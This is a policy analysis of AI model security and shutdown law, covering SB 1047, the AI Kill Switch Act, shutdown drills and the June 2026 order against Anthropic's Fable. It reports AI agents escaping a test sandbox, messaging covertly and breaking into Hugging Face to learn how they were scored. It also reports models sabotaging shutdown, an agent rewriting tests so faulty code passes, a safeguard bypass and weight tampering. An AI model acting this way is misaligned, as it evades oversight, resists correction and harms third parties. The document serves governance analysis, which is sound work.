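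Competition makes developers reluctant to accept such costs alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but now argues that some of those protections make sense only if other companies adopt them too. This is a good argument for a legal duty, which would bind every competitor in a legislature's jurisdiction. It wouldn't bind developers in China, though, and people who fear losing to them will want a lower required level of security.

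In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The delay could grow if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic is right to improve security before training starts, but it set the standard itself and will also decide whether it has met it.

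A drafter could require SL3 now, with an outside test, and SL4 once a model crosses a defined capability threshold. Developers would have to start preparing for the higher levels much earlier, since secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan.

### Open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no point in guarding its own copies, so the EU code's security commitment ends when the weights become available for download.

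The duty still has some value before the weights are released. A theft at that stage would take away the developer's chance to decide, after testing, that the model is too dangerous to publish. Someone could also tamper with the weights, for example to make the model write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and everyone who downloaded it would get the altered version. California's wording covers tampering because it includes unauthorised modification as well as transfer. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file so people can check that they have downloaded exactly what it posted, but the hash can't show whether anyone altered the weights before the developer posted them.

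## Building the capability to shut a model down

A developer can in principle stop every copy of its model if the weights have not been stolen or published. Few laws require developers to have this capability. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

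Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, they mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents, which act through software tools. Some incidents involve cars and robots, so the data are only a rough guide to frontier models, but they suggest that developers don't automatically acquire the means to stop a system.

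### Six kinds of shutdown

The phrase "kill switch" suggests one button. A developer may need at least six different controls:

| Kind of stop | What the developer needs | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Control of the program that runs the cluster, and a recent saved copy | Every copy saved so far |
| Stop inference | A command that reaches every server running the model | Anything the model's agents have already set going |
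| Cut off an account or a pattern of use | A way to recognise the customer or the pattern | The same person under another account |
| Disable one ability | A filter in front of the model, or more training | With a filter, the ability itself, which stays in the weights |
| Return to an earlier version | The old weights, and hardware to run them | Flaws that both versions share |
| Stop every copy the developer controls | A complete list of copies and of who can stop each | Any copy missing from the list |

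Stopping a training run is technically simple, because thousands of chips work in step under one program, but the cost is an obstacle. Northfield AI, the invented developer, trains its Cedar 4.0 model on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, so an idle cluster wastes $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. If Northfield saves the model every hour, a sudden stop also loses up to an hour's work, worth as much as another $200,000. An engineer who sees something odd will weigh those costs before stopping the run. Reinforcement learning complicates a shutdown, because many copies of the model may be attempting tasks on test computers, and the command has to halt those too.

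To stop inference, Northfield can close the gateway through which customers' requests arrive. That blocks new requests within seconds, but the servers will still finish the ones they have already accepted. This takes a minute at most for a chatbot's answer but may take hours for an agent's task. Northfield therefore also needs a command that ends the work on the servers.

Blocking some users from a model can be harder than shutting it down for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes it, so it cut off everyone.

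Blocking a pattern of use has a similar problem. Suppose Cedar receives 50 million requests a day, and 500 come from criminals looking for flaws in hospital software. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop 450 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones a day. Northfield could tolerate blocking that many legitimate requests for an afternoon, but probably not for a month.

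Disabling a single ability takes longer if the developer has to build a new filter. The Commerce Department had acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method and restored the model worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. The filter left the underlying skill in place, since Fable has the same weights as Mythos. Retraining might weaken the skill, but it takes time, and the developer then has to retest the model.

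Returning to an earlier version is quicker if the developer has prepared for it. Northfield must reserve hardware to run Cedar 3.0 and keep its weights, which gives it another file to protect. If the old version is also six terabytes, loading it at 10 gigabytes a second takes ten minutes for each group of servers. Returning to Cedar 3.0 doesn't help if it has the same flaw, which is likely when a developer has built one version from the other.

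### Partners, agents and customers

If Northfield sells Cedar through two cloud companies that run the model on their own servers, its engineers may have no way to log in and stop those copies. Northfield then has to write contracts that require each company to stop the model within a set time when asked, confirm that it has stopped, and keep a contact available at any hour. Even careful partners add risk. If Northfield and the two cloud companies each have a 95% chance of stopping their copies on time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is only about 86% (0.95^3).

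An AI agent might also resist being shut down. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, made most models more likely to resist. These were mostly 2025 models in artificial situations, and a benchmark of more realistic, harmless tasks found a resistance rate of about 16%. Even that rate is far too high for a developer to rely on the model's cooperation.

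A model only produces text. As Perez explains, a separate program turns that text into an action, such as sending an email, with an account or password that the program holds. The developer or its customer can stop that program like any other software, by cancelling the password or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. This works only if the agent can't alter the controls, so they belong on machines and accounts it can't access.

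Cutting off an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. When OpenAI halted the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. Stolen passwords for an outside service are even harder to deal with, because usually only that service can cancel them.

Stopping abruptly can also cause harm. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where operators shut down in a fixed order because a sudden halt can cause the release they want to prevent. An agent stopped while moving a hospital's patient records to a new system might leave half of them in each. Northfield therefore needs a normal stop that lets each agent reach a safe point and an immediate stop for when the agent itself is the danger. The EU's AI Act requires a stop that brings a system to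 "a halt in a safe state", but only for high-risk systems. Perez notes that the Act doesn't settle who may order the halt or on what evidence.

Customers also need a fallback. If Northfield has only enough spare hardware for Cedar 3.0 to handle a quarter of Cedar 4.0's traffic, it has to decide beforehand which customers to serve. An emergency dispatcher should presumably come before a company that writes advertisements. Northfield may not know which customers run emergency services, because many buy access through another company's product, so it would have to ask those resellers in advance. The dispatcher also needs a manual procedure or a second supplier, since the flaw might affect both versions of Cedar.

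### How SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown"

California's vetoed bill was the best-known attempt to require this capability by law, and its definition changed several times. Under the first version, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown only until the developer determined that the model had no hazardous capabilities.

By early June 2024, the draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody or control of the developer or of anyone who operated a computing cluster. Including cluster operators made the definition very broad. If a start-up downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it and ran it on a rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have custody of that copy. The draft exempted models obtained under a standard licence that the parties hadn't negotiated, which presumably included most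 open releases.

That exception didn't satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the Chamber calling the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret." The Chamber argued that developers couldn't safely publish their models' weights if the law held them responsible for uses beyond their control. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable.

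The committee proposed a shorter definition that applied to the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, so a developer would no longer need to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. The committee also explained that developers could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than into the model. It wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded wouldn't contain "an immutable kill switch".

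In August, Fei-Fei Li still objected that people would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off. The sponsors could point to the committee's amendment, but the wording still left room for this objection because the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model". The final bill applied it to both. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required developers, before they began training, to be able to "promptly" enact a full shutdown.

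The sponsors were right on the narrow point that nothing in the final text would have let a developer delete a model from someone else's computer. Li's worry about the incentive to publish weights is harder to dismiss. The Chamber's complaint about liability had little to do with the definition of a shutdown, so narrowing that definition couldn't resolve it.

The rewriting also removed a useful part of the earlier definition, which expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement" and so would have covered the chips that Northfield rents. Under the final wording, a court would have had to decide whether Northfield "controls" the copies of Cedar that its cloud partners run. A drafter could avoid this dispute by covering any copy that the developer can stop or can require another company to stop.

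### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, puts more of the detail into the statute. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

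For companies that meet its cost and revenue tests, the text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives member's office would have the Department of Homeland Security write a rule within 90 days. Under that rule, each company would have to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop inference of its covered technology;
2. terminate users' access to it;
3. suspend access for any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
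4. shut the technology down.

The suspension clause is broad, since users often breach a chatbot's terms of service, mostly in trivial ways. But it requires only that the company be able to suspend those users, which any developer that bills its customers can probably do already. Suspending a pattern of use takes more work, for the reasons Cedar's hospital example shows.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it isn't clear what the last item adds to the first two. The term might mean removing the model from every server, so that nobody can restart it with one command. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, twice as long as it would have for the binding rule. Companies might therefore have to build the capability before the standards came out.

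Training is missing from the list, although it came first in SB 1047's definition. One could argue that shutting down a "technology" includes ending its training, but a company facing $4.8 million a day for an idle cluster would surely argue the opposite. The omission might have seemed harmless when training meant little more than predicting text, but OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another, and first got around the limits on their internet access, during training runs in May 2026. A drafter should add "pause or stop training" as a separate item.

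The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. The company could slow inference, limit users' access or reduce the model's computing power. It could also disable one capability, suspend the model, shut it down, or move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to weigh the risk that any of these measures might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would only require the department to consider making companies able to throttle their systems, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu says that the bill would require companies to have that ability.

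The law should provide more firmly for throttling because it gives people time to respond with less disruption than a shutdown. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face were limited by their own speed, running them at a tenth of that speed would have made the attack take 25 days instead of two and a half. The bill lists "compute allocation" among the things a company might throttle, which could also let the department write rules that cover training.

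### Covered incidents and loss of control

The reporting duty, and the department's emergency powers, depend on the definition of a covered incident. The event must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and fit one of four descriptions:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- the technology does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
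- the technology conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the company faces a "loss-of-control scenario".

Loss of control means the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the technology's own weights.

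Unlike California's SB 53, this definition doesn't require an injury, so it could cover early warnings that the California law misses. But it may also cover far too many incidents. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is pursuing a goal nobody intended. If Cedar does that once in every 100,000 tasks and performs ten million tasks a day, Northfield has 100 covered incidents a day. The bill excuses a company's trivial failures to comply if the company corrects them within 30 days, but that exception doesn't cover trivial incidents. Roll Call reports that officials would decide which incidents count, but the posted text gives them that power only over the definitions of covered companies and technology.

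A workable definition might cover unintended behaviour that gets past a security control, affects someone else's computers or continues after an instruction to stop. Under this definition, Northfield's engineers would handle the rewritten test themselves, but an escape would count even if it harmed nobody.

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill doesn't list what the report must contain or set a shorter deadline when lives are in danger, as California and New York do. It also doesn't count theft of the weights by a person as a covered incident.

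### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off and without direct internet access, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which Perez summarises, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems before it knew where the agents came from, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a statement that month.

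OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier, and took some time to stop completely:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary |
| 5 July | Took an internal software service offline after finding that agents had gained control of it |
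| 7 July | Resumed cyber tests after blocking the known weaknesses |
| 19–20 July | Investigated a new alert, stopped the running tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Reported that everything running the prototype's family of models had stopped |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference of the prototype and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more saved version from the same family |

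On 27 June, OpenAI apparently had the means to stop the test, but its staff chose not to. A duty to maintain a shutdown capability wouldn't have changed that decision. It might have helped in late July, when OpenAI took more than a week after halting the tests to find the last running copy. The company was working hard on the problem with outside experts but still missed this copy, which few people used. Any rule on shutdown should require an up-to-date list of copies, including experimental ones. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload, which suggests that in July its staff had no quick way to halt them everywhere.

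The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that it would fall outside the law, because the definition of a covered incident excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast cites the same clause and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved an unreleased model.

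There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" that "simulates real-world conditions". By 11 July the agents had left the controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers weren't a simulation. On this view, the test legally ended where OpenAI's control did, so the break-in wasn't part of it. The phrase "or other structured testing" weakens this reading, because the bill neither defines it nor requires a controlled environment for it. A court might still read that requirement into the phrase, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any escape by calling the work a test. The agents' earlier activity, inside OpenAI's own network, would be harder to bring within the definition.

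The exclusion of unreleased models is also only partial. OpenAI sells access to other models, and once a company is covered, the duty extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity", a term that depends only on the cost of the computing. The prototype could qualify if GPT-5.6 Sol does, because OpenAI describes the two as similar in scale. Sol was also involved, and OpenAI offers it to customers, though not in the stripped-down form used for the test.

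The bill fits the attack poorly because its drafters didn't know about the attack when they wrote it. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Lieu's office used the attack to promote the bill, but its announcement refers to future cases in which a "deployed" model goes rogue.

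If the attack did count, the due date for OpenAI's report would depend on when the 15 days started. If they started on 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If they started on 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using an internal service to get around the limits of the test, it would have been due on 12 July, during the attack.

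Congress could fix both gaps with a short amendment that excludes structured testing only "while its effects remain within an environment that the company controls", and states that the duties cover models in training and internal use. Structured tests would then trigger the duties only if their effects spread beyond that environment. This would address companies' objection that such tests are meant to provoke dangerous behaviour, and that having to report all of it would discourage them from looking.

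### Copies that nobody can switch off

A file of weights can't contact its developer or check for a stop command. The software that runs the weights could, but anyone with the file can write different software. Training the model to stop at a secret phrase wouldn't help much either, because whoever holds the weights can keep the phrase from reaching the model or fine-tune the model to ignore it.

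Shutting down an open-weight model therefore means little more than closing the developer's own service and asking websites to remove the file. If another company also hosts the model, customers can move there, perhaps within a day. A shutdown duty can work for closed-weight models, and Lieu pointed to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" when he argued for the bill in August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

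The duty can sensibly cover only copies the developer controls, so a developer can escape most of it by publishing the weights, which also makes the model impossible to stop. Supporters of open models reply, correctly, that the benefits depend on nobody being able to withdraw the models. A hospital that has built its software on an open model, for example, doesn't have to worry about a sudden US government order to shut it down. Because publication can't be undone, the decision to publish matters much more than anything the developer can do afterwards. A cautious developer could offer the model only through its own servers for several months, while it can still switch it off, and then publish the weights if nothing alarming happens.

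Stolen copies are no easier to shut down. If a thief compressed Cedar's weights to half a byte each, the resulting 1.5-terabyte file would fit in the memory of two servers, each with eight 192-gigabyte chips. A criminal group could own those servers outright. If it rented them instead, the cloud company could cut it off, but would first have to work out which of its many small customers was running Cedar.

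Perez cites a proposal to build off-switches into AI hardware. In one version, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new authorisation. This could shut down a stolen or downloaded model, but it would also stop anything else running on the chip, and it would not affect the millions of chips that companies have already sold without the switch.

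## Testing a shutdown and deciding who may order one

A developer that has built these controls must also show that they work, preferably before an emergency, and somebody needs the authority to order their use. The AI Kill Switch Act covers authority in some detail but doesn't mention drills. The only audit it requires comes after an emergency order, so a broken control could go unnoticed until it is needed.

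### What a shutdown drill should measure

A drill is a rehearsed stop with a written result. Northfield AI, the invented developer, might record one like this:

| Item | Specimen record |
|---|---|
| Scope | Cedar 4.0 in one region: 1,000 running copies, 700 on Northfield's servers and 300 at two cloud companies |
| Trigger | A fake alert at 03:00 that an agent is probing a power company's network |
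| Who knew in advance | Four planners, an outside observer and the cloud companies' security chiefs; customers knew only the week |
| Time to decide | 22 minutes |
| Time to halt after the decision | 40 seconds for 950 copies, 10 minutes for 992, 3 hours 10 minutes for all |
| Copies that stopped late | Eight at one cloud company, whose night contact didn't answer |
| Services that failed | Three of the 40 customers that provide critical services had no working backup |
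| Restart | Four stages over five hours, after two managers approved the evidence |

The last copy stopped 3 hours and 32 minutes after the alert, though Northfield could advertise this as a 40-second shutdown because 95% of the copies stopped that quickly. Stopping 99.2% of the copies within ten minutes of the decision removes most of the capacity available to criminals misusing Cedar, but if Cedar itself is the danger, the other eight copies may be enough for it to carry on.

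The drill has to test people as well as software. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. Engineers may hesitate too, especially if stopping would idle an expensive cluster. So the staff on duty shouldn't know that the alert is fake, and the observer should time how long they take to decide separately from how long the system takes to halt.

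The record counts only the copies on Northfield's list. An inspector could look for others by checking servers at random. If Northfield has 12,500 servers and an unlisted model is running on 1% of them, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding it. If the model is running on only one server, the chance falls to 2.4%. The planners could run a better test by hiding a small, harmless model somewhere in the company and seeing whether the shutdown reaches it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the drill should also include the agents the company actually uses.

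A full rehearsal on the current model would cut off real customers. Northfield can instead stop one region at a time, as in the example, with a way to reconnect any critical service whose backup fails. When it retires an old model, it can also move the customers elsewhere and then stop every copy at once. Stopping the training cluster for half an hour would cost between $100,000 and $300,000, depending on how much unsaved work is lost.

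As with security tests, a run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems, so an official should ask for details of each failure as well as the pass rate.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has the best-documented halt system of any frontier developer. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out precautions during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

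*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a running job. When staff or a monitoring program triggers a stop, Control Room receives the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. That software briefly stores recent permissions, so a stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds, a delay OpenAI wants to eliminate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

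This design partly solves the problem of forgotten copies. Even an unlisted copy needs permission to run, so it stops with the others unless it can get around the check. That would have helped OpenAI in July, when the company took days to find the last version of the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after its monitoring system picked up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A case that used both periods in full would take an hour and 35 seconds, with the halt itself taking about 1% of that time.

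Automatic stops can remove most of that delay. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the model's behaviour is ambiguous, a person presumably still has to decide.

The figure also covers only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started may keep running after the output stops. If 1,200 agents each produce 100 tokens a second, they can still write 4.2 million tokens in 35 seconds. The figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's public services run on a separate system with its own emergency procedures, according to 凤凰网. A regulator should treat the 35 seconds as a testable claim by the company and ask for the drill results behind it, including the slowest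 halt and any job that didn't stop.

### Starting again

A shutdown rule must also specify when the developer may restart. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed fully specified what a developer must preserve after a stop or when it may resume.

In 2026, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed the jobs one by one and moved safety research to the more secure environments first. In mid-August a significant number of jobs were still paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was holding its largest planned run while smaller runs tested the safeguards. According to its November account, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models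 again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

In another case, OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use because it had taken actions that its users hadn't authorised. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company turned those incidents into new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring limited access. This is a good way to restart a model, because the model has to pass a test based on the behaviour that led to its withdrawal.

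Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A law could build on that by requiring a short file on the cause of the problem, the repair and the evidence that the repair works. Someone who doesn't manage the stopped project should approve the file.

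### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

Perez found that no American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running model. In June 2026, however, the government used export controls to bring about a shutdown.

Anthropic released Fable 5, and the less restricted Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that it had informed the government several times about the planned release of Fable and that officials hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source said that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that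 they didn't describe.

Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order barring every foreign national, including its own employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The shutdown took nine hours from the telephone call and under five from the order, and a drill would not have shortened the dispute that took up the first four hours.

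The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that further tests showed less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response to it seemed far out of proportion.

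An administration official gave Axios another reason for the order, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic couldn't have met that condition by improving a filter.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

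Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority is plausible, at least for model weights. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the same problem and adds that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, even though the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

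Rozenshtein's main criticism would apply even if the order was lawful. The government had no published standard for when a model was dangerous enough to stop, so Anthropic couldn't know what it had to disprove. Rozenshtein calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. This criticism is convincing whichever side was right about the bypass, because a government with good evidence could have met a reasonable standard.

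### How an order would work under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would supply a process. Under the text posted by the U.S. House of Representatives member's office, an emergency order would go through these steps:

1. **Determination.** The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, determines that a covered incident has occurred.
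2. **Consultation.** In making that determination, the Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill doesn't require either to agree.
3. **Order.** The Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting the model down.
4. **Preservation and notice.** As soon as practicable, the company preserves the weights and the records of the system's activity. It also tells operators and users, as far as it can, how the order may affect them.
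5. **Confirmation.** The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
6. **Audit.** The Secretary verifies this through system records, an inspection or another forensic review.
7. **Petition.** The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
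8. **Court review.** The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline. A company that violates the emergency provisions faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

Suppose Northfield receives an order at 18:00 on Friday 3 December 2027. It must petition by 18:00 on Sunday, and if it waits until then, the Secretary has until Friday 10 December to answer. Cedar could therefore be offline for a week before anyone has to reconsider the order. The deadline for going to court is 1 February 2028, but the bill doesn't appear to stop Northfield from filing on the first day. Federal courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't expressly prevent that.

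Preserving the weights is sensible because investigators may need them to find out what went wrong. It also means a shutdown under this bill can't involve deleting the only copy. However, the bill doesn't say how long an order lasts or what the company must show before restarting. It also doesn't require the Secretary to give the company reasons, and Northfield could hardly write a useful petition within 48 hours without them.

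The first step is a weak point because the Secretary can't act until a covered incident has occurred, even if there is a credible warning. The bypass reported in June would probably not have qualified. Researchers had prompted Fable past a filter, but the model hadn't pursued a goal of its own or hidden anything from a monitor, and nobody had been hurt.

### Anthropic's proposal for a court decision

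Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the June order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. In October the company offered a draft bill that would leave the decision to a court. The court could block a model only for an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

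For harm caused by a model's unintended actions, the Kill Switch Act requires only ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and for a loss of control it requires no harm at all. The two proposals also differ in whether they look at past events or future ones, which can matter more than the numbers:

| Situation | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets Cedar past a filter, and nobody is hurt | Probably no order | Probably no order |
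| Cedar hides its actions from a monitor but has done no harm yet | Order possible | Only if the court finds an imminent threat above the threshold |
| Police learn that criminals will use Cedar to attack a power grid tomorrow, endangering hundreds of lives | Probably no order, because no incident has occurred | Order possible |
| Cedar's unintended actions killed 12 people last month, and Northfield has repaired the flaw | Order possible | No order if the repair removed the threat |

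Anthropic was the target of the June order, so it has an obvious interest in a high threshold. The government might also struggle to prove an imminent threat of a particular size, because a model that deceives its monitors may give no clear sign of what it will do next. But the company is right to want a judge involved before a long shutdown. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to court need not be slow.

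Congress could combine the two approaches. The Secretary could order a stop, with written reasons, after a covered incident or on credible evidence that one was imminent. The order would lapse after 72 hours, which is longer than the Hugging Face attack lasted, unless a judge extended it. To get an extension, the government would have to present its evidence while events were still recent.

### Objections to a government shutdown power

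Opponents fear that officials would use the power against companies they dislike, and the June case gives them good reason. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although the order was voluntary. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. An official told Axios that other models didn't reach Mythos's level, but outsiders had no published test to check that claim.

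Supporters of a kill switch law can reply that the government did all this without one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which strongly criticised the shutdown, objected that officials had used the least accountable tool available. A statute could replace that tool with a stated standard and review by a judge. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, also attacked the government's case but thought the White House needs to be able to demand a takedown for a good reason, with some deference in an emergency.

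This reply works only if Congress makes the new procedure the only way to stop a model's public service on safety grounds. Without that limit, officials could still have chosen export controls in June, even if the Kill Switch Act had been law, because export controls offered fewer safeguards. Even with the limit, officials could apply informal pressure. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, which was backed only by voluntary agreements.

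A shutdown could also harm hospitals, utilities and others that rely on the model. The June order came with "no warning or transition period", according to the think tank CEPA, which argues that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt the people who defend against them. The Kill Switch Act's instruction to consider disruption to critical infrastructure applies to the rules on shutdown capability, not to emergency orders. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, which isn't the same as weighing the damage the order itself would do.

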